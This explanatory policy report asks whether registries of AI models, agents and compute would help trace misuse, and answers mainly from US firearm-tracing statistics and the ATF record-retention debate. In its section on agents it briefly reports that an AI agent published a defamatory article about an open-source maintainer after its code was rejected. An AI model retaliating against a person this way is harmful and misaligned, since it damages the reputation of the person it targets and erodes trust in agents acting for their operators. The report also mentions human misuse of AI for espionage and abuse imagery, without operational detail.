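# Would registries of capable AI systems help trace and deter misuse? Lessons from firearm tracing and registration

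## What is a registry, and how could it help against misuse?

A registry is a central record that links an identified object to a responsible person or organisation. Governments keep registries of companies, medical devices, food plants and products that contain nuclear material, and some keep registries of guns. In recent years, researchers and officials have proposed registering the most capable AI models, the software agents built on them, or the computer chips they run on. One purpose is to let investigators trace a harmful act to whoever committed it. Firearms are the obvious source of evidence on whether this works, because police have traced guns to people for decades and guns are dangerous, common and easy to pass on.

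*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), which proposes national registries of advanced AI models, starts from the familiar example of company registration. A company that registers has to name an agent who will accept legal papers on its behalf, so anyone with a claim against the company knows where to send them. Many lawsuits could not begin without the companies register, though nobody expects it to solve crimes by itself.

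### Registries, tracing systems and licensing

A gun registry, as the American gun-control group Giffords describes it, requires individuals to record their ownership of a firearm with a designated law enforcement agency. An officer who has a gun's serial number can then look up its registered owner in one place. If the agency has also indexed the records by owner, the officer can also list the guns a given person has registered.

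A tracing system follows one object through scattered sales records after a crime, without a central file of owners. The United States uses this system for most guns. A federal agency, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), does the tracing, and its *National Firearms Commerce and Trafficking Assessment* (2023) describes the procedure. Licensed manufacturers and importers must put a serial number on every gun, and every licensed business must record where it got each gun and who received it. When police recover a gun and request a trace, ATF takes the markings to the manufacturer or importer, then works through the wholesaler and dealer to the first retail purchaser. Dealers keep their records until they close down, when the records go to ATF. Even then, according to ATF's *Firearm Records Retention Periods* (2026), the agency cannot search the stored images by a person's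 name, so it cannot use them to find a particular person's guns.

This design is deliberately roundabout because federal law forbids a general registry. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Federal Gun Registry Prohibitions and ATF Record Retention Requirements* (2024) identifies four statutory provisions against one. However, ATF keeps a central registry of machine guns, short-barrelled shotguns, silencers and some other weapons that Congress singled out in 1934, and several states have registries that grew out of their own permit schemes.

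Licensing means requiring permission to acquire or use something, whether or not the object is registered. Federal law requires anyone in the business of making, importing or dealing in guns to have a licence. A state could license gun owners without keeping a list of guns, or keep a list without requiring licences. McKernon and colleagues want registration without licensing for AI. Developers would report information about a model before releasing it, but would not need approval. However, the proposal would also fine developers who fail to register and make businesses check that any advanced model they use is on the register. This goes some way towards licensing, because developers would have to register before businesses could use their models, even if no official judged whether the models deserved approval.

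### Models, agents, operators and compute

An AI model is a computer program that processes inputs and generates outputs such as text, images or code. Most of today's models learn from data and store what they learn in their weights, the numerical parameters that determine how they respond. Misuse of a model can be as simple as having it write scam messages. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted among users of its model Claude, and scams and fraud are among the report's seven areas of harm.

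How much a registry could help depends heavily on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on a provider's servers, so the provider can log its use by account. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's hosted programming tool, to carry out an espionage campaign against roughly thirty targets.

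Anyone can download and run the parameters of an open-weight model, and the developer has no log of how the model is used afterwards. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

An AI agent is software that uses a model to carry out tasks through tools such as browsers, email or code. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds that an agent works with little or no human oversight and may hand parts of the job to other agents. In early 2026 an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun published a defamatory article about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the programming library Matplotlib, after the project rejected the agent's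 code.

The operator is the person or organisation that deploys an agent. MJ Rathbun's operator later came forward and called the affair a social experiment, but he stayed anonymous, so the victim still didn't know his name even though the agent's actions were public. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that he ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts and rotated between several AI models.

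Compute means the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. A gang could misuse it, for example, by renting chips through a shell company and retraining an open-weight model to write malicious software.

### Four uses of a record

The most obvious use is finding a culprit. After a gunman killed seven people at an Independence Day parade in Highland Park, Illinois, in 2022, agents traced the gun he had left behind. ATF (2026), in a leaflet defending its tracing centre, says the trace gave investigators the name of the original purchaser, Robert Crimo III, who was the gunman. It says they had not known about him before the trace, and that police arrested him within hours.

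Many traces are meant to find a gun's supplier. According to ATF's *National Tracing Center Fact Sheet* (2025), a trace typically starts when an agency has recovered a gun and wants to know how its possessor got it, so the police often already have a suspect. In a 2023 case from Atlanta, a dealer reported young men paying cash for military-style weapons in bulk. Agents traced about 116 guns during the investigation, found other dealers selling the same kinds of weapon, and linked the guns to more straw purchasers, people who buy a gun while hiding that it is for someone else. The investigation led to an organisation smuggling weapons to Mexican cartels. A record that can't identify who fired a particular gun can still help expose trafficking, because the pattern across many sales matters more than any one name.

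A record may also deter people who know they are in it. Giffords argues that registration makes owners accountable and discourages illegal sales. For example, a man asked to buy a gun for a friend with a criminal conviction may refuse if he expects detectives to come to him first. This deterrence works before any crime is committed, even if police seldom consult the record. But it requires people to believe the record would lead police to them, and it does little to deter anyone who is not in it, such as a thief or someone running a downloaded model on their own machine.

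Last, a registry can show regulators which systems exist, even when no crime has happened and there is nothing to trace. For McKernon and colleagues, this is a large part of the case for registering models, since governments otherwise depend on what AI developers choose to tell them. But knowing what exists does not by itself give a victim anyone to hold responsible. In *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, a paper on China's national identity system for AI agents, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) argue that even perfectly detailed monitoring of an anonymous actor does not identify a defendant. In their view, when an agent commits fraud or breaks a contract, only a reliable link from the act to a specific legal person has legal force, though visibility, reputation and preventive controls are useful alongside it.

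### The attribution chain

Attribution means identifying the person or organisation responsible for a harmful act. A record leads to attribution only if five steps succeed in order.

1. Someone detects the object. Police recover the gun, or a victim realises that an AI system was involved and keeps some evidence of what it did.
2. The object carries a readable mark, such as a serial number on a gun or an identifier that ties an agent's actions to an account.
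3. The mark leads to a record. The dealer kept the paperwork, or the AI provider kept the logs and can find the right ones.
4. The record names the current holder, and not someone who sold the object or gave it away years ago.
5. The holder is the culprit. The registered owner's son did not take the gun, and nobody had stolen the account.

He and colleagues use a coarser version for AI agents, with one step from the action to the agent and another from the agent to its legal principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. They acknowledge that the second step has a weakness, because a "straw principal" can be a definite, properly verified legal person and still not be the one responsible.

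Every step of the trace worked at Highland Park, but other cases in the same leaflet show that steps can fail. After the 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life in Butler, Pennsylvania, an emergency trace of the rifle led agents to its original purchaser, in the town of Bethel Park. The shooter was someone else, Thomas Crooks, and ATF identified him only with further intelligence that arrived while agents were on their way to the purchaser. After a 2023 mass shooting in Los Angeles County, police found nothing on the gun in California's own system, and the federal trace then identified the suspect. So a central database is not automatically more complete than a paper trail. ATF chose these cases to show its work at its best, so they are evidence that tracing can succeed, but not of how often it does. The agency says that roughly 75% of trace requests produce a usable lead, but that figure covers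 only guns the police already have, and a lead may be no more than the name of the gun's first buyer.

The chain can be written as a product of probabilities. Let D stand for detecting the object, M for a readable mark, R for finding the record, H for the record naming the current holder, and C for that holder being the culprit. The upright bar means "given that". Then:

P(reaching the culprit) = P(D) × P(M | D) × P(R | D, M) × P(H | D, M, R) × P(C | D, M, R, H)

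Tracing can fail in most cases even when each of its five links usually holds. In an invented example with 1,000 crimes, each link holds 80% of the time. Investigators detect the object in 800 of the crimes. In 640 it has a readable mark, in 512 the mark leads to a record, in about 410 the record names the current holder, and in about 328 (33%) that holder is the culprit.

The conditions after the bars matter because each probability applies only to the cases that survived the earlier links, and those cases are not a fair sample of all crimes. Criminals who file off serial numbers mostly drop out at the mark. Those who remain may be more careless, so the later links may hold more often for them than for criminals in general. A rate from a broader group can also be too high. Most gun owners may still have the guns they bought, but guns that turn up at crime scenes are more likely to have changed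 hands. Multiplying five rates from five unrelated surveys would therefore give a number with no clear meaning.

A registry could improve two of the links in the formula, finding the record and naming the holder. A central file makes the record quicker to find, and if the law requires a new entry at every transfer, it also keeps the holder's name up to date. A registry does not help to detect the object, restore a missing mark or show that the holder was the one who misused it. In the invented example, a flawless registry would raise the two links it improves from 80% to 100%. If the other three stayed at 80%, the overall rate would rise from 33% to 51%, so tracing would still fail in about half of cases.

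### One gun, many copies

The comparison with firearms has a weakness. A gun can change hands many times but is only ever in one place, whereas model weights are a file that anyone who has it can copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the release of weights as irreversible. Hosting sites can take a model down, which deters many casual misusers, but motivated ones can find a copy that somebody else has saved or reposted.

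An entry for an open-weight model would therefore work more like a book's ISBN than a gun's serial number. An ISBN identifies the publisher and edition, but not who is reading the book. The step in tracing that depends on identifying the current holder would fail, because there may be thousands of holders, some of whom have altered their copies.

With a hosted model, the difficulty is linking a harm to the account behind it. The weights stay with the provider and customers only send requests, much as a shooting range lends out guns and keeps a sign-in sheet. The provider may well hold the account name, but as Chocron and colleagues point out, it can't see what effects the requests have in the world. The victim sees the effects but doesn't know which account was responsible. Agents make tracing harder because they are easy to create and act across many organisations' systems.

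Compute is the part of AI most comparable to a gun, because a chip is in only one place at a time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that high-end AI chips are easier to account for than algorithms because they are specialised and take up a lot of physical space in data centres. However, the person using a chip may be a customer who rents it remotely by the hour.

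## How does a gun trace work, and how often does it succeed?

To trace a gun, a police officer must first read its markings correctly. These include the serial number, the maker, the calibre and, on an imported gun, the importer's name and the country of origin. The officer enters these details into eTrace, a website that ATF runs for police agencies in the United States and abroad. Nearly 91% of requests arrived this way in 2021, according to ATF's *National Tracing Center Overview* (2023), though agencies can still send a form by post or fax. The request goes to the National Tracing Center, the only US office that traces crime guns. It accepts requests only from agencies carrying out a criminal investigation.

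### From the serial number to the buyer

The centre first checks the description against its reference tables, because police initially misidentify about 30% of guns. Staff can correct most of these mistakes immediately. They then search for the gun in records that ATF already holds, which sometimes completes the trace. For example, a dealer who sells two or more handguns to one person within five business days has to report the sale to ATF. If the gun was part of such a sale, the buyer's name may be on file. ATF used these reports to complete about 7% of traces in 2021. It keeps the buyers' names for only two years, unless a trace has linked the gun to an investigation.

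If nothing matches, the centre asks the manufacturer or importer, the wholesaler and the dealer in turn who received the pistol, and each has 24 hours to answer. ATF can require a dealer who ignores the deadline to send in three years of sales records, but it has not had to do this since 2002. Some manufacturers, importers and wholesalers also let the centre look up serial numbers in their electronic records. The records stay with the company, and the centre can search them at any hour without waiting for staff to respond. It used this service more than 310,000 times in 2021.

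Often the dealer has closed, so the centre's staff search scanned copies of the shop's records themselves. ATF's *Crime Gun Tracing Updates and New Analysis* reports that staff used out-of-business records to complete 46% of all requests in 2022 and 2023, or 587,636 out of about 1.28 million. American tracing therefore relies heavily on a central store of sales records. In June 2025 the collection held roughly 1.3 billion images, and ATF says that staff cannot use character recognition to search them for a serial number. The centre also had a backlog of about 47 million newly arrived pages in 2021.

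The search ends with Form 4473, which the buyer filled in at the dealer's. Staff enter the buyer's details into ATF's system, and the officer can read them in eTrace. Usually this buyer is the first retail purchaser. If he later sold the pistol to a neighbour, the trace will not show it, because no dealer recorded the sale. If he sold it to a pawnbroker with a federal licence, the pawnbroker had to record it, and the centre can sometimes find a more recent buyer. A programme for identifying such resales completed nearly 6% of traces in 2021.

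### How long a trace takes

Routine traces take seven to ten days on average, according to ATF's web page *National Tracing Center*, last updated in 2024. ATF aims to complete urgent traces in less than 24 hours, according to its fiscal year 2022 fact sheet, *The National Tracing Center*. The police agency requesting the trace decides whether to mark it as urgent.

The centre was slower in 2021, when ATF reports that the average across all requests was 16.1 days and the median was 10.1, so a minority of traces took far longer than the typical one. In 2012 the average was 5.0 days and the median 2.8. Requests rose by 64% between those two years while the number of staff barely changed, and ATF attributes the delays largely to this and to outdated technology. A ten-day wait may not matter much in a trafficking investigation that lasts several months, but it would have been far too long at Highland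 Park, where agents ran an urgent trace while the gunman was still at large.

### How many traces name a purchaser

Among guns that police recovered in the United States, the centre named a purchaser for 252,345 out of 337,903 (74.7%) in 2017 and 411,207 out of 515,121 (79.8%) in 2023. Almost all of the improvement came before 2022. The data analyst Jeff Asher (2026) calculates in *How New ATF Firearms Trace Data Helps Tell A Story* that the share first passed 80% in the 2025 data.

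ATF counts 84% of the trace requests it received in 2021 as "completed". That includes any trace that confirmed who made or imported the gun, even if the centre never found a buyer, so the figure doesn't measure how often tracing succeeds.

Other ATF figures give a lower rate. In its 2026 proposal on how long to keep sales records, ATF counts 464,325 successful traces in fiscal year 2024, when the centre conducted 614,995 traces, a success rate of 75.5%. For fiscal year 2025 it counts 477,401 successful traces, and ATF's *Facts and Figures for Fiscal Year 2025* gives 654,879 requests received, a rate of 72.9%.

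The gap between these rates and the 80% probably comes from which requests ATF counts. *ATF gun traces data*, by the news outlet The Trace, notes that ATF's annual data leave out duplicate requests, buyback guns and guns that people hand in. The centre's total workload also includes guns from abroad, which are harder to trace. *Foreword by ATF Director Dettelbach* reports that only 36% of the crime guns recovered in Mexico in 2022 and 2023 were traced to an American purchaser. About four in five is a fair summary for guns recovered inside the United States, if "success" means only that the centre found a buyer's name.

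### Why traces fail

In 2021 the centre could not complete 88,602 requests, 15.7% of the total, even by the loose standard of confirming the maker or importer. ATF gives four main reasons:

- The description of the gun was invalid or inadequate (48,164 requests).
- The request duplicated another one (20,817). These are failures only on paper, since the centre already had the gun in hand.
- The gun dated from before the Gun Control Act of 1968, which introduced the marking and record-keeping rules that tracing depends on (18,288).
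- The police agency stopped the trace, typically because its information about the gun was wrong or incomplete (1,333).

In 2000, the same four problems caused 33.2% of requests to fail. The improvement since then came partly from training police to describe guns properly and partly from the passage of time, as guns from before 1968 fell from almost 12% of requests to about 3%.

Criminals sometimes remove the serial number. Between 2000 and 2021 police submitted 204,387 guns with obliterated serial numbers, and the centre traced 28% of them. In 2021 it traced 2,164 out of 9,362, or 23%. Such guns made up only 1.7% of that year's requests, but this may understate how common they are, because an officer who can't read a number may not ask for a trace. Requests may also undercount privately made firearms that never had a number, for the same reason.

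A trace can also get past the manufacturer and then fail at a shop with poor paperwork. ATF carried out 8,472 compliance inspections of gun businesses in fiscal year 2025 and found no violations in 4,604 of them, just over half. ATF reports that the most common violation by far was failing to keep an accurate, complete and timely record of guns coming in and going out, which inspectors cited 40,763 times. Many of these errors may be trivial, and one careless dealer can account for hundreds. ATF's four reasons for failed traces do not include bad entries in dealers' records, so it is hard to say how many traces fail because of them. Destroyed records are a narrower problem. In fiscal year 2021, when dealers were still allowed to destroy records more than 20 years old, only 0.26% of traces failed because a dealer had done so.

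### What a successful trace finds

A successful trace identifies the gun's retail purchaser, who may not be the person who had the gun when police recovered it. ATF has compared purchasers with possessors, the people whom police connected with the guns. The table applies that comparison to all 1,036,680 trace requests for guns recovered in the United States in 2022 and 2023.

| Result of the request | Number | Share of successful traces | Share of all requests |
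|---|---|---|---|
| No purchaser named | 211,855 | n/a | 20.4% |
| Purchaser named, but someone else had the gun | 460,173 | 55.8% | 44.4% |
| Purchaser named, no known possessor | 258,694 | 31.4% | 25.0% |
| Purchaser named, and the purchaser had the gun | 105,956 | 12.8% | 10.2% |

Out of every 100 guns that police asked ATF to trace, about 80 were traced to a purchaser, and in about 10 of those cases the purchaser was also the known possessor. The previous five years were similar, with purchaser and possessor matching in 12.2% of successful traces.

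The 12.8% is a minimum, because some of the unknown possessors may have been the purchasers. If all of them were, the share would rise to 44%. Among cases with a known possessor, about 19% were a match. The match rate is the closest measure in these figures of the fourth link in the attribution chain, the chance that a record names the current holder. It is far below the 80% in the invented example, mainly because guns change hands after the recorded sale.

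A trace gives the purchaser's name, but the police have to supply the possessor's. In the traffic stop, the officers already know who was driving the car. If the trace returns the driver's name, they learn that he bought the pistol himself, which may be useful in court but does not give them a new suspect. The 10% is therefore not the share of cases in which tracing catches the culprit.

A trace is most likely to produce a new suspect when nobody knows who had the gun, as at Highland Park. But the 25% of requests with a named purchaser and no known possessor also include guns with no suspect to find, such as a revolver that someone found in a park and gave to police. ATF's comparison does not separate the two kinds of case.

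### What police can do with someone else's name

When the purchaser and the possessor are different people, detectives can ask the purchaser where the gun went. He may say that he sold it to his cousin, who may name the next person. Or he may say that it was stolen, and there may be a dated police report. If he can't explain how his new pistol ended up with a stranger, detectives may suspect a straw purchase. Interviews can thus extend the search beyond the paperwork, provided that police can find the purchaser and that he remembers the sale and is willing to talk.

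Several traces together can be more useful than one. An agency can search all its past requests in eTrace by almost any detail, and agencies in the same state can agree to pool their results. A detective might notice that one woman bought five pistols that police later took from five different men. In 2022 and 2023, nearly 10% of the guns that the centre traced to a purchaser had been part of a reported multiple sale.

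ATF treats a mismatch between purchaser and possessor as one indicator of trafficking, along with a short time-to-crime. A mismatch alone can't be a strong indicator, because it occurs in more than half of successful traces and people sell, lend and lose guns for ordinary reasons. It is more informative when the same purchaser appears in multiple traces or the gun was nearly new.

Some traces help prosecutors even if the purchaser's name produces no useful leads. ATF explains that in prosecutions under the Gun Control Act, the government may use licensed businesses' records to show that a gun moved between states or countries. Records from the manufacturer or importer can be enough to show this.

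### Which guns police trace

These percentages describe guns that police recovered and chose to trace. ATF warns that these guns are not a random sample of the guns criminals use, that police do not trace every crime gun, and that some traced guns were never used in a crime.

Most traces do not involve a shooting. Asher finds that the four most common categories since 2012 have been a firearm under investigation, possession of a weapon, a weapon offence and a found firearm. ATF links about 3% of the guns traced between 2019 and 2023 to a homicide and about 10% to other violent crimes. Dettelbach reports that ballistic evidence linked about 6% of traced crime guns to at least one shooting, although this share misses shootings for which police had no cartridge cases to compare. The overall success rate of 80% therefore mostly reflects illegal possession and similar cases, and the rate for murder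 weapons could be higher or lower.

Tracing also depends on local police practice. Fewer than half of American police agencies had joined eTrace by 2021, with participation ranging from 80% in Virginia to 19% in South Dakota. If a large city started to trace every gun that residents find or officers confiscate, the national figures would gain thousands of cases with no known possessor, even if crime in the city had not changed. ATF considers the data from places where police trace comprehensively to be representative of the guns that offenders use there. That seems too generous, since even these data cover only guns that police obtain. They omit the shooter who throws his pistol in a river, who is probably more careful than one who keeps it in his car.

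Trace statistics can't show how often police recover a gun, which is the first link of the attribution chain. If police recovered the weapon in half of a city's shootings and traced 80% of those weapons to a purchaser, they would have a purchaser's name in only 40% of the shootings. In many of those, the purchaser would not be the shooter.

### How often a trace helps to solve a case

ATF's trace statistics cover whether a trace identified a purchaser, but not how many purchasers detectives then interviewed or how many trace requests led to an arrest or a conviction.

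ATF says in its leaflet about the tracing centre that roughly 75% of traces produce usable leads and that traces are critical in solving thousands of crimes a year. The 75% figure is almost exactly the share of traces that named a purchaser in fiscal year 2024, which suggests that ATF counts every named purchaser as a usable lead, whether or not anyone used it. Even 10,000 solved crimes a year would equal only about 1.5% of the requests the centre received in fiscal year 2025.

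That percentage would be an unfair measure of tracing as a whole, since police often request traces to find a gun's supplier. Traces cost ATF an average of about $58 each in 2021, so they could be worth making even if they rarely identify a culprit. A better measure would count how many violent crimes in which police had a gun but no suspect ended in the arrest of the purchaser or of someone the purchaser led them to. It would also compare these crimes with similar cases in which the trace failed, because detectives would have solved some of them anyway, from witnesses, cameras or fingerprints.

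## What does the time between sale and crime show?

Time-to-crime is the time from a gun's last known sale by a licensed dealer to its recovery by police, so it can be much longer than the time from sale to crime. If a man buys a pistol in January 2020 and shoots someone with it that March, but police don't recover it until January 2023, its time-to-crime is three years rather than two months.

The starting date can mislead as well. Time-to-crime is counted from a pawnbroker's resale if the tracing centre finds the record, but not from a private sale. In California, almost all transfers, even gifts and private sales, have to go through a licensed dealer. Laqueur, McCort and colleagues (2023), in *Trends and Sources of Crime Guns in California*, found that the state's median time-to-crime between 2010 and 2021 was 14.9 years counting from the first recorded sale and 12.8 years counting from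 the last. Even the shorter figure is an upper limit on how long the offender had the gun, because guns also change hands illegally. A privately made firearm has no time-to-crime, since no dealer sold it.

### Why the median fell and rose again

The time between sale and crime is usually shorter in states without strict gun laws like California's. ATF reports that the national median fell from 4.2 years in 2017 to 2.1 in 2021, then rose to 2.9 in 2023. The share of traced guns that police recovered within a year of sale rose from 20% in 2019 to 32% in 2021, then fell back to 20% in 2023.

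A surge in gun sales can shorten the median time between sale and recovery even if traffickers do nothing differently. In a hypothetical town, shops sell 1,000 guns a year, each gun stays in circulation for ten years, and police recover one in every hundred guns each year, whatever their age. They recover 100 guns a year, ten from each year of sales, and the median age is five years. Then sales double for two years. After that, 12,000 guns are in circulation and police recover 120 a year, 40 of them less than two years old. The median falls to four years and the share under one year old rises from 10% to 17%, though police are no more likely to recover a new gun than before.

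Gun sales also surged in 2020. ATF estimates that licensed businesses sold at least 12.4 million guns in 2019, 20.5 million in 2020 and 17.9 million in 2021. By 2023, many of the guns from the surge were two or three years old. That would also explain why 49% of guns traced that year were less than three years from sale, up from 42% in 2019, even though the share under one year had returned to its old level.

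However, the surge in sales probably explains only part of the increase. The number of traced guns less than a year from sale rose from about 56,000 in 2019 to about 117,000 in 2021. Sales in the years those guns were sold were only about 55% higher, which alone would have brought the number to roughly 86,000. More tracing can't explain all of the remainder, because traces of guns more than a year from sale grew by only 12%. Traffickers may have bought more guns, or the new buyers may have been more likely to commit crimes or lose their guns to thieves. Violence also rose, and Laqueur and colleagues note that the national gun homicide rate increased by almost 35% between 2019 and 2020.

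In California the decline began well before the surge. Among handguns that police recovered in violent crimes, the median time since the last recorded transaction fell from 15 years in 2010 to 4 in 2021, and it fell fastest between 2014 and 2018. Californians were buying more handguns throughout the decade, and bought three times as many in 2020 as in 2010. Laqueur and colleagues think this growth may explain part of the fall, but that criminals were probably also getting some newly bought guns.

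### ATF's test of theft against diversion

ATF also uses time-to-crime to assess whether criminals get their guns mainly from thieves or from people who divert guns soon after buying them, such as straw purchasers. ATF reasons that a burglar doesn't know how old a gun is before stealing it, so if most crime guns were stolen, their ages should match the ages of all the guns that dealers have sold. If straw purchasers supply many crime guns, new guns should be overrepresented among them.

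ATF tested this by comparing the sale dates of traced guns that police recovered in 2023 with its estimate that about 235 million guns were sold from 2003 to 2022. The table gives some of ATF's figures and the ratio between them.

| Year of sale | Share of sales, 2003–2022 | Share of traced guns recovered in 2023 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 6.7% | 22.0% | 3.28 |
| 2021 | 7.6% | 16.4% | 2.16 |
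| 2020 | 8.7% | 15.5% | 1.78 |
| 2018 | 5.3% | 5.5% | 1.04 |
| 2015 | 5.9% | 4.0% | 0.68 |
| 2010 | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.36 |
| 2003 | 2.8% | 0.5% | 0.18 |

Guns sold in 2022 were thus 3.28 times as common among traced guns as among sales. ATF describes this as overrepresentation "by almost 328%", but 3.28 times as many is 228% more. It makes the same mistake with guns from 2020 to 2022, which were 23% of sales and 53.9% of traced guns, a ratio of 2.34. It also describes these as guns with a time-to-crime of less than three years, but a gun sold in January 2020 and recovered in December 2023 was almost four years from sale. Even with these corrections, recently sold guns are overrepresented among traced guns, and ATF concludes from this that "diversion of non-stolen firearms is a prominent source of crime guns".

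The test is good evidence against the theory that most criminals get their guns from thieves who steal at random. California's theft reports are also evidence against it. Laqueur and colleagues found that about 8% of recovered crime guns had an earlier theft report. This is a minimum, because some owners never report a theft. But for theft to account for half of the recovered guns, stolen guns without a report would have to outnumber those with one by more than five to one.

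But ruling out random theft does not establish that straw purchasers and crooked dealers are responsible. Thieves may take newer guns without knowing or caring how old they are. A thief who breaks into a car may be more likely to find a pistol that its owner recently bought to carry than an old shotgun, and Laqueur and colleagues report that thefts from vehicles have risen nationally. A preference for pistols could have the same effect. ATF's sales estimates include every kind of gun, whereas 74% of the guns traced in 2022 and 2023 were pistols. If pistols have become a larger part of the market, they will be newer on average than guns in general, and a criminal who wants one will tend to end up with a newer gun whether he steals it or buys it.

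Some buyers still have the gun when police recover it, and may have committed the crime themselves. *Purchaser, firearm, and retailer characteristics associated with crime gun recovery* (Robinson, McCort and colleagues, 2024) followed guns sold in California and found that police were more likely to recover a gun in a crime if its buyer was young or had previous arrests. If a 22-year-old buys a pistol in spring and police arrest him with it in autumn, it counts as a new crime gun even though nobody stole or diverted it.

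Older guns may also drop out of use because owners lose them, break them or put them away for decades. Police seizures have little effect on the total, since Robinson and colleagues found that police had recovered only 0.8% of the handguns in crimes. Still, the ratios in the table suggest that age matters in some way beyond quick diversion. Relative to sales, guns from 2018 appear almost six times as often as guns from 2003, even though both had been on the market for years. A straw purchaser normally hands a gun over soon after buying it, so straw purchases could explain this difference only if the guns then circulated among criminals for a long time.

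### What a short time means for one gun

ATF investigators treat a time-to-crime of less than three years as a possible sign of trafficking. Nearly half of all guns traced in 2023 had a time-to-crime that short, so this sign alone does little to narrow the search.

A one-year limit is more selective. *Predicting Short Time-to-Crime Guns*, a study of California sales records, describes recovery within a year of sale as a very strong indicator of possible illegal activity by dealers or traffickers. The study counted 15,945 such guns, or 0.2% of transactions between 2010 and 2020, so these recoveries are rare among guns sold, although they are common among guns traced. A dealer whose guns keep turning up within months is worth investigating. A single quick recovery is weaker evidence, because it may only mean that police arrested the buyer or that someone stole the new gun. Among stolen guns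 that California police later recovered, half turned up within 257 days of the theft.

A short time between sale and crime also isn't a sign that someone smuggled the gun from another state. ATF found a median of 2.1 years for guns that police recovered in the state where the dealer sold them, and four years for guns that had crossed a state line. The longer times may be partly due to people moving to another state and taking their guns with them.

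### How long do records stay useful?

If most crime guns are fairly new, old sales records may not be worth keeping. The question of how long to keep records also arises for AI providers' logs. In May 2026 ATF proposed to let dealers discard most sales records after 20 or 30 years, and to apply the same limit to the out-of-business records it keeps. Until 1985, dealers had to keep their records permanently. After that they had to keep them for 20 years, and since 2022 they have had to keep them for as long as they stay in business.

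ATF accepted comments on the proposal until 4 August 2026. *Modernize*, the agency's web page listing changes to its record-keeping rules, still marked it as a proposal when last updated on 16 November.

The main evidence for the change is that a shrinking share of traces use old records. ATF found that 89% of successful traces in fiscal year 2024 used records less than 20 years old, up from 75% in 2015. The other 49,920 successful traces in 2024 needed older records.

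The gun-control group Everytown for Gun Safety opposes the change. Its *Comment on Proposed Rule on "Firearm Records Retention Periods"* (2026) argues that a small percentage can still be many investigations, and that up to about 50,000 traces a year need records more than 20 years old. ATF's own figures support this. The percentage fell mainly because police traced far more new guns, while the number of traces needing records that old declined only from 55,036 in 2015 to 49,920 in 2024. The number needing records more than 30 years old rose from 23,135 to 29,377. Everytown also objects that ATF cited the increase in short times between sale and crime up to 2021 but left out the fall by 2023.

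Two errors in ATF's notice make old records look less useful than they are. One is in a table that lists only 24,885 traces that needed records more than 20 years old in fiscal year 2025, about half the number for 2024. But the notice also gives 477,401 successful traces for 2025, of which 426,429 used newer records. That leaves 50,972, slightly more than in 2024. ATF seems to have put the number for the first half of fiscal year 2026 in the 2025 row, since there were 228,812 successful traces in that half-year and 203,927 of them used newer records, which leaves exactly 24,885.

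The other error affects the choice between keeping records for 20 years and keeping them for 30. ATF says that keeping records for the extra decade would have allowed almost 10,000 more successful traces in 2024. But its table shows 10,691 traces that used records 20 to 25 years old and 9,852 that used records 25 to 30 years old, so the correct number is 20,543. ATF appears to have counted only the second half of the decade.

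Everytown errs in the opposite direction by suggesting that the true loss could exceed 67,000 traces a year. It takes the share of guns with a time-to-crime of more than 20 years, 12.9%, and applies it to every trace request, including those that failed. Applying that share only to the 2.3 million US crime guns that ATF traced to a purchaser between 2017 and 2023 gives about 42,500 a year.

### What a time limit would cost

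Nearly all the traces at stake depend on records that ATF holds from dealers that have closed. ATF counted 48,319 traces in 2024 that used such records more than 20 years old. Under its proposal, the retention period for these records would start when ATF receives them, not when the dealer sells the gun. If a dealer sold a pistol in 1998 and closed in 2015, ATF could keep the record until 2035 even with a 20-year limit. The immediate loss would therefore be smaller than 49,920 traces a year, but ATF's estimate does not account for this. Everytown adds that ATF would also have to change its current schedule with the National Archives, which lets it destroy scanned records only once they are at least 50 years old.

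The period before 2022, when dealers could already discard records after 20 years, is a poor guide to what would happen under ATF's proposal. Everytown cites ATF's earlier finding that 16,324 traces failed between 2010 and 2021, about 1,360 a year, because dealers had destroyed the records. Of these, 1,013 were in cases of homicide or attempted homicide. But throughout that period ATF kept the records of closed dealers indefinitely. It would destroy those records for the first time under the proposal, as Parsons (2026) points out in *ATF Proposal Would Make Older Crime Guns Untraceable*, an article for Everytown's news site.

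The National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA, thinks the loss would matter little. Its *ATF Director Corrects Gun Control Advocates on Regulatory Reform* (2026) argues that the records identify only the first retail buyer, and that most criminals get their guns from sources that keep no records. NRA-ILA suspects that gun-control groups really want the records as a partial registry of owners. It also notes that ATF's figures don't show whether tracing old guns helps solve cases.

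The last objection is fair, and it weakens Everytown's claim that tens of thousands of gun crimes a year would be more likely to go unsolved. Someone who bought a pistol in 1998 may have sold it long ago, or may be dead. ATF could test how much this matters by checking how often the purchaser and the possessor are the same person, separately for old and new sales. If the purchaser of a 25-year-old gun almost never still has it and can rarely say where it went, the record is of little use. But ATF hasn't shown that dealers would gain much from discarding their records. It describes the benefit to them as "of unknown magnitude" and says that only 17% of licensees have been in business for 20 years or more.

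Everytown expects old records to become more important again as the guns from recent years of high sales age. ATF's data offers some support for this. Guns sold around the early 1990s form a bulge in the data that grows older each year. In 2015 they accounted for 20,605 traces, more than guns sold in the following five years. In 2024, 30 to 35 years after their sale, they accounted for 10,686 traces, about half as many as in 2015 but still more than guns sold in the following five years. Americans bought at least 20 million guns in 2020, and those guns will be 20 years from sale in 2040.

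## How do guns move beyond the records?

However long dealers keep their records, an entry goes out of date once the gun changes hands without a new entry. *Observations on Underground Gun Markets* (Cook, 2015) reports that in Chicago, the guns police took from gang members had a median age of 11.6 years, but offenders had typically got their guns only a few months before using them. A gun usually changes hands several times in between, and researchers rarely have data on those transfers.

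### Six routes out of the records

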